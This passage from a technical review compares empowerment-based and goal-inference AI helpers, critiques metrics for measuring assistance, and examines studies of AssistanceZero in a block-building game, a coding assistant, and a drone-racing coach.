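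Maximizing empowerment harmed bystanders, but pursuing the user's goal harmed them at least as often, and far more often when the helper was powerful. According to the paper's appendix, the goal-directed helper could see the user's goal, so mistaken inference doesn't explain the difference. The percentages count any loss of control, however small, so they don't show how serious the harm was.

Yang and colleagues also tried a helper that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment helper had disempowered the bystander, this helper increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. With several bystanders, the helper would need to know what each of them can do, and someone would have to decide how much each person's control should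 count.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that gives more weight to people with little power. They also object that ordinary empowerment ignores people's limited rationality and whether they can reach their goals reliably. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they calculate $C_g$, the discounted probability that she would reach it if she behaved as people usually do. Her power is

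$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Two goals she is certain to reach then give her one bit of power, while four goals she has a 50 per cent chance of reaching give her none. To combine the power of several people, they use $P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$. At $\xi = 1$, $P$ is 1 if two people have two bits each, and about −0.09 if one has four bits and the other has none.

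This measure requires no belief about anyone's actual goal, but it does require a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, two of the things that make assistance games hard to build. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves tests to a companion paper.

### Empowerment as a training signal for language models

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for people's short-term satisfaction may undermine their longer-term empowerment. The paper uses "empowerment" in a broader sense than the formulas above.

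*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) turns the formal idea into a training method for coding assistants. When a programmer writes routine code, each word is easy to predict, so her choices reveal little about the finished program. The assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make.

To create training examples, the researchers cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the code that follows. They keep the longest continuation whose probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. At $\eta = 0.32$, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest two pieces, since $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ but a third would bring the product down to 0.77. The researchers give the language model only the code so far, not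 the problem the program has to solve.

In tests on 554 programming problems, a larger language model played the programmer. With an assistant based on Llama 3.1, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of the problems after this training. The best alternative with the same base model solved 7.0 per cent.

Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The results were:

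| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were significant. The study doesn't report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner. Shorter suggestions alone may explain part of the preference, but in the simulated tests, assistants trained on short continuations of a fixed length did worse than the new assistant.

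The predictability of text is also only loosely related to empowerment. Predictable text can't carry much information about the future, but unpredictable text may not either. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. In practice, the assistant completes what most programmers would write next, like a helper that places the blocks common to every likely plan.

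*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a related quantity, how much language model agents influence their environment, as an indication of their ability. A high score does not show whether the user has gained any control.

### Choosing between the two

Goal inference should do better when the likely goals are few or have a common structure, when the human's actions distinguish between them, and when she can correct a wrong guess. Empowerment should do better when the true goal may be missing from the helper's list, when one obstacle blocks almost everything she might want, or when a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

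The two approaches overlap. Like an empowerment helper, a helper that maximizes expected reward while unsure of the goal will clear a path that leads to most of the possible goals. But once it knows where the human is going, it stops keeping the other paths open, which an empowerment helper would continue to do. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, and a helper could do this by protecting the human's options until it is confident enough about the goal to act on it.

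As of October 2026, nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in a complex three-dimensional game. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes earlier work in which an agent in a Minecraft-like world rebuilt its surroundings to preserve its own empowerment, not a player's. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game could be used for the comparison, but it would favour inference because every goal is a house and the player never runs out of blocks.

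## Measuring whether a helper helps

Any comparison between helpers also depends on what the researchers count as help. Studies of helper agents mostly use five measures:

- regret, the reward lost compared with a helper that knows the goal;
- completion, the share of the task that gets done;
- effort saved, usually a count of the person's actions;
- speedup, which compares the time a task takes with and without the helper;
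- ratings by the people who worked with the helper.

### How a good score can mislead

Suppose a house needs 100 blocks. A player working alone takes 100 actions, or 200 seconds at two seconds per block. A careful helper places 10 blocks, all correct. A busy helper places 50, but 20 of them are in cells that should stay empty. The player breaks these 20, and each repair takes five seconds because she has to notice the mistake first.

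| | Alone | Careful helper | Busy helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks from the helper | – | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong blocks from the helper | – | 0 | 20 |
| Blocks the player places | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Blocks the player breaks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Player's actions | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Player's time | 200 s | 180 s | 240 s |
| Speedup | – | 11% | −17% |

The busy helper places three times as many correct blocks as the other helper but saves the player the same number of actions, and it slows her down. The building game's measure of the helper's share subtracts damage, so it would give both helpers 10 per cent. This measure is fairer than counting correct blocks, but it leaves out the time she loses.

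If the player skips the repairs, she takes only 70 actions, and the busy helper seems to have saved 30 per cent of her work even though the house is only 80 per cent correct. A count of actions therefore means little without the completion rate. The completion rate isn't enough by itself either, because a player who would finish the house anyway scores 100 per cent with a useless helper.

Rework also occurred in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests with simulated players. The player trained with PPO, which builds very fast, took 389 actions alone. It took between 401 and 537 with each of the eight AssistanceZero helpers, and the house was no more complete. With the helper that the researchers later gave to real people, it took 450. The helper's wrong guesses probably created extra work for a player that would soon have placed the right blocks anyway.

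Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero using speedup, which does register this kind of harm, because wasted time can make it negative. But averaging speedups can hide the harm again. Suppose two tasks each take 100 seconds alone, and a helper halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The speedups are 100 and −50 per cent, which average 25 per cent, although the two tasks now take 250 seconds instead of 200. Dividing time with the helper by time alone instead gives 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 and correctly show a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues divide their action counts this way.

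Regret measures how far a helper falls short of what was possible, not how much it helped. Suppose a helper that knew the goal could save the player 5 actions in one game and 50 in another. A helper that does nothing in the first game has a regret of 5 actions, while one that saves 30 actions in the second has a regret of 20, although it is far more useful. Researchers also need to know the true reward to calculate regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could calculate it in their teaching experiment because they had chosen the simulated human's reward.

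People's ratings can reflect annoyance and surprise, which the other measures leave out, but people can only rate what they notice. They may also value something other than speed. Most participants in Fu and colleagues' robot-arm study preferred the helper, although it didn't make them noticeably faster.

### Two helpers that learned by imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two helpers modelled on common ways of training language models. The first, which they call the pretrained helper, is the counterpart of a code-completion tool such as GitHub Copilot, which learned from programs that people had written. To get similar examples of finished work, the researchers had their combined behaviour clone build houses from the training set in 10,000 games. They then deleted the plan from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action.

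In play, this helper does what it expects the human to do next. The researchers adjusted its predictions with a *temperature* of 0.3, which means raising every probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling, so that the helper mostly acts when it is confident. If the network gives one block a probability of 60 per cent and a step to the left 40 per cent, the adjusted helper places the block 79 per cent of the time. If the 60 per cent is instead spread evenly over ten different blocks, the chance that it places any of them drops to about 2 per cent.

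The other helper was trained by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the usual next stage in training a chatbot, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers written by people. This helper learned to imitate the actions of the experienced player who had assisted in nine of the recorded games. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose helper built the largest share of the house.

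They then tested all three helpers with the combined piKL player:

| Helper | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated player 27 per cent of its actions, while the imitators saved about 2 per cent. The pair also completed at least as much of the house, so the saving didn't come from leaving more of it unfinished. AssistanceZero's margins are much wider than the others' in all three columns, which suggests that it played fewer than the 1,000 games the paper reports for each helper. The gap in human actions is still far larger than the margins.

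AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same simulated player. But familiarity can't explain the whole result, because in the wider set of pairings six other simulated players needed 10 to 32 per cent fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Only the fast PPO player needed more.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't compare their helper with one trained by RLHF, which they argue doesn't fit the building game. RLHF usually trains a single agent, but the game has two players. When RLHF is used on language models, raters compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. The equivalent in the game would be comparing single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that supervised fine-tuning alone often makes a language model nearly as good as RLHF does.

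These are good reasons not to copy the usual procedure. Raters could still compare one minute of play with another, although someone would have to work out how to train a helper from those judgements while a second player is acting. The results therefore show that AssistanceZero beat imitation, but not how it would compare with a helper trained on people's ratings.

### Sixteen people and four ways to build

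Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with 16 people, paying each $20 and assigning each a different house from the test set. Each participant built their house five times, first alone for practice, and then once alone, once with the SFT helper, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human. The order of the last four builds varied from person to person.

The expert was Micah Carroll, an experienced Minecraft player who had also led the Overcooked study of training partners. Only the participants could see the plan. They could display all of it as transparent blocks, display only the blocks they could place at that moment, or hide it. None of the helpers, including the expert, had seen the houses before, according to Laidlaw and colleagues' project page.

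People get faster when they build the same house again, so if everyone had built alone first and with AssistanceZero last, practice by itself could have made the helper look useful. The researchers used a *Latin square*, a set of orders in which every condition appears equally often in every position. With 16 people, each condition came directly after the practice round for four of them and last for another four. This balances the effect of practice, but someone who has just worked with the expert may still judge the next helper more harshly by comparison.

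The study was single-blind. The participants didn't know what kind of helper they had, or even whether the three helpers differed. After each house, they rated the helper from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |

AssistanceZero's advantage over the SFT helper is clear even with so few people. The paper describes AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful" as the expert in a caption, but reports a "sizeable gap" in the main text. The numbers fit the second description better, since its score of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale and about three fifths of the way from the SFT helper to the expert.

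Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). A one-sided test checks only for a reduction. The more common two-sided test, which also checks for an increase, could have given a p-value of up to 0.1. The researchers show the size of the reduction only in a chart, on an axis that runs from −40 to +20 per cent.

In a summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues write that their helper lets people build "with less effort". Their count includes placing and breaking blocks, but not walking, looking around or working out what the helper is doing. Some questionnaire items bear on this, such as whether people could predict what the helper would do and whether they preferred building with it to building alone. The average responses to these items also appear only in a chart.

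### Learning from a correction

Participants often commented on mistakes. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the helper would remove others like them, as it did with the walls that were one block too tall. They said the SFT helper was no help at all.

The helper learned to respond to corrections without a programmed rule. It sees which player last changed each cell, and in training, blocks that the human broke usually didn't belong in the plan. Walls also tend to have an even height, so when the human breaks one block of a top row, the rest of the row becomes less likely to belong, and breaking those blocks then has a positive expected reward.

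If a row has ten extra blocks, such a correction saves the player nine actions. But the helper placed those blocks, so the player has still spent one action and some attention on a problem she wouldn't have had without the helper. The training reward counts only part of this. A wrong block that the helper removes ten steps later loses $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.4$ points, but there is no penalty for distracting the player.

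Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often corrections worked or how often the helper misinterpreted them. For example, a player might break a block in the top row to make a window. If the helper then removed the rest of the row, it would have overgeneralized from her correction.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The SFT helper was fine-tuned to imitate a single assistant, using only nine games. It started from the pretrained helper, which had learned from 10,000 games, but those games showed a person building rather than someone helping. The SFT helper's failure is therefore weak evidence against imitation in general. Hundreds of games with several good assistants might have produced a much better helper.

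The methods also differed in what they could learn from. AssistanceZero trained on millions of steps in a simulator that counted the points and revealed the plan afterwards. The SFT helper never trained on points, which affected it only when the researchers used about 74,000 test games to choose its settings. This difference is partly the purpose of the comparison, since an assistance game gives a helper such a reward to learn from. But it means the comparison can't separate the benefit of the assistance game from the benefit of any training with reward.

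PPO is the better check on this point because it could use the same simulator and reward as AssistanceZero. It still built far less of the house, so access to the reward wasn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a PPO helper in the human study. They also did not train the SFT helper further with reward, as companies usually do after fine-tuning a language model.

The task was easy to measure and unusually clear. Every participant had a complete plan before placing the first block, and by the fifth round had built the same house four times. Someone inventing a house would hesitate, try things out and change her mind, so her actions would be a less reliable guide to what she wanted. The houses were also small enough that people working alone in the earlier recordings had nearly finished one after 20 minutes.

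The expert's rating of 4.0 also needs to be read with caution, as a reference point for one expert working under the program's restrictions and not as a limit on how useful human help can be. The recorded games allowed no conversation, and the description of the study doesn't mention any. A person who could ask "How high should this wall be?" would probably have been more helpful than a silent one.

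### What one session leaves out

The human study didn't test what happens when a player changes her goal, and a participant who builds a single house has no reason to change it. Outside the laboratory, a player may decide halfway through that she wants a flat roof. A helper that has become sure of the old plan could then treat her changes as mistakes and undo them. AssistanceZero's training didn't include this situation either, because each game had one fixed plan.

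People may also come to depend on a helper. Under the building game's shared reward, a helper that takes over every roof gets full credit, even if the player never learns to build one. That may suit a player who only wants a finished house, but not one who wants to become a better builder. The helper can't represent the second player's goal because its set of possible goals contains only house plans.

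Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, measured skill directly. They trained a program to coach people in a simulated drone race. The learner wants fast, clean laps now, while the coach earns reward for how well the learner would fly without it. If $r$ is the reward for flying well and $a^L$ the learner's own action, the value of a state $s$ to the coach is

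$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a^L_{t+k})\right]$$

where the sum assumes that all help stops at time $t$. Because the two players have different rewards, Wang and colleagues point out, this is not an assistance game. It could become one if the learner herself put the same value on flying well alone.

The coach steers together with the learner. It mixes an expert program's command $a^*$ with hers:

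$$a = \lambda a^* + (1-\lambda)\, a^L$$

At $\lambda = 0$ she flies alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ the expert program takes over. The coach chooses $\lambda$ separately for the two steering controls and changes it during the flight.

The coach was trained on simulated learners whose skill could rise after a success or a failure. The designers assumed that beginners gain most from small successes and skilled pilots learn more from failures. Suppose a success improves a beginner's skill with probability 0.10 and a failure with probability 0.02. If help raises her success rate from 50 to 90 per cent, her chance of improving rises from 6 to 9.2 per cent. For a better pilot, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.08, the same help reduces the chance from 5.5 to 3.5 per cent. The coach should therefore help the beginner but not the better pilot.

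The coach can't observe a real person's skill, so it keeps a belief about their skill at each gate on the course and updates it based on how quickly they get through. A helper makes the same kind of inference about a person's goal.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to three coaches, 11 to each. One was the adaptive coach, another reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the third changed the person's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. The third is the closest to an ordinary helper. Everyone flew two laps without help, then up to 15 training laps in about 40 minutes, then two more laps without help. Participants controlled only the steering, to keep the task manageable.

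| Coach | Change in lap time | p | Change in failures per lap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | −27.9% | 0.005 | −3.52 | < 0.001 |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% | 0.21 | −2.00 | 0.027 |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% | 0.62 | −1.11 | 0.38 |

Only the group with the adaptive coach improved significantly on both measures. But the direct comparisons between groups were not significant (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16), so the study doesn't establish that this coach was better than the others. If the true differences are as large as the observed ones, a study would need roughly 30 to 45 people per group to detect them reliably.

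Every group also had a coach that gave spoken hints and visual cues, so the study can't show how much people would have learned by practising alone. The final test came straight after the training, so it couldn't measure how long the improvement lasted. The reported results also don't compare how well people flew while each coach was helping, so they don't show whether people learned least from the coach that helped them most during a lap.

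Even so, the design measures loss of skill, which the building study couldn't. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants also built once without help, some before working with any helper and some after working with all three. But only four people built alone at each point in the order, and practice with the same house would hide any loss.

### Designing a stronger test

A stronger test of a building helper could combine the two designs. Participants would build a new house alone, work with one helper over several sessions and then build another new house alone. Another group would practise for the same time without a helper. If the helped group finished more houses during the sessions but built worse than the other group at the end, the researchers could weigh the benefit against the loss.

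The players should differ from the five people behind the simulated human. A helper trained on a few players may do well with people who build in a similar way. The result with the PPO player suggests that a very fast builder could be worse off with help. Reporting results separately for beginners and experts would show any such harm, which an average over 16 people could hide.

The goals should also come from outside the dataset. Players could build bridges, towers or something of their own invention, without a plan on the screen. The researchers could not count correct blocks exactly during the game, but they could ask each player afterwards to mark what she had wanted, and then compare that with what the helper built. They could also give some players a changed plan halfway through, to see how long the helper keeps working towards the old one.

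Researchers should measure harm separately. They could count the wrong blocks the helper placed, the player's correct blocks it broke, and the time the player spent on repairs. They should report the worst sessions as well as the average, because a helper that saves most people ten minutes may still ruin one house in twenty.

Several expert humans, some of them allowed to talk, would give a better reference than one silent expert. A program given the plan would show how much help the task allows. A helper fine-tuned on far more assisted games, then trained with the same reward as AssistanceZero, would show how much of AssistanceZero's advantage comes from planning with an explicit prediction of the goal.
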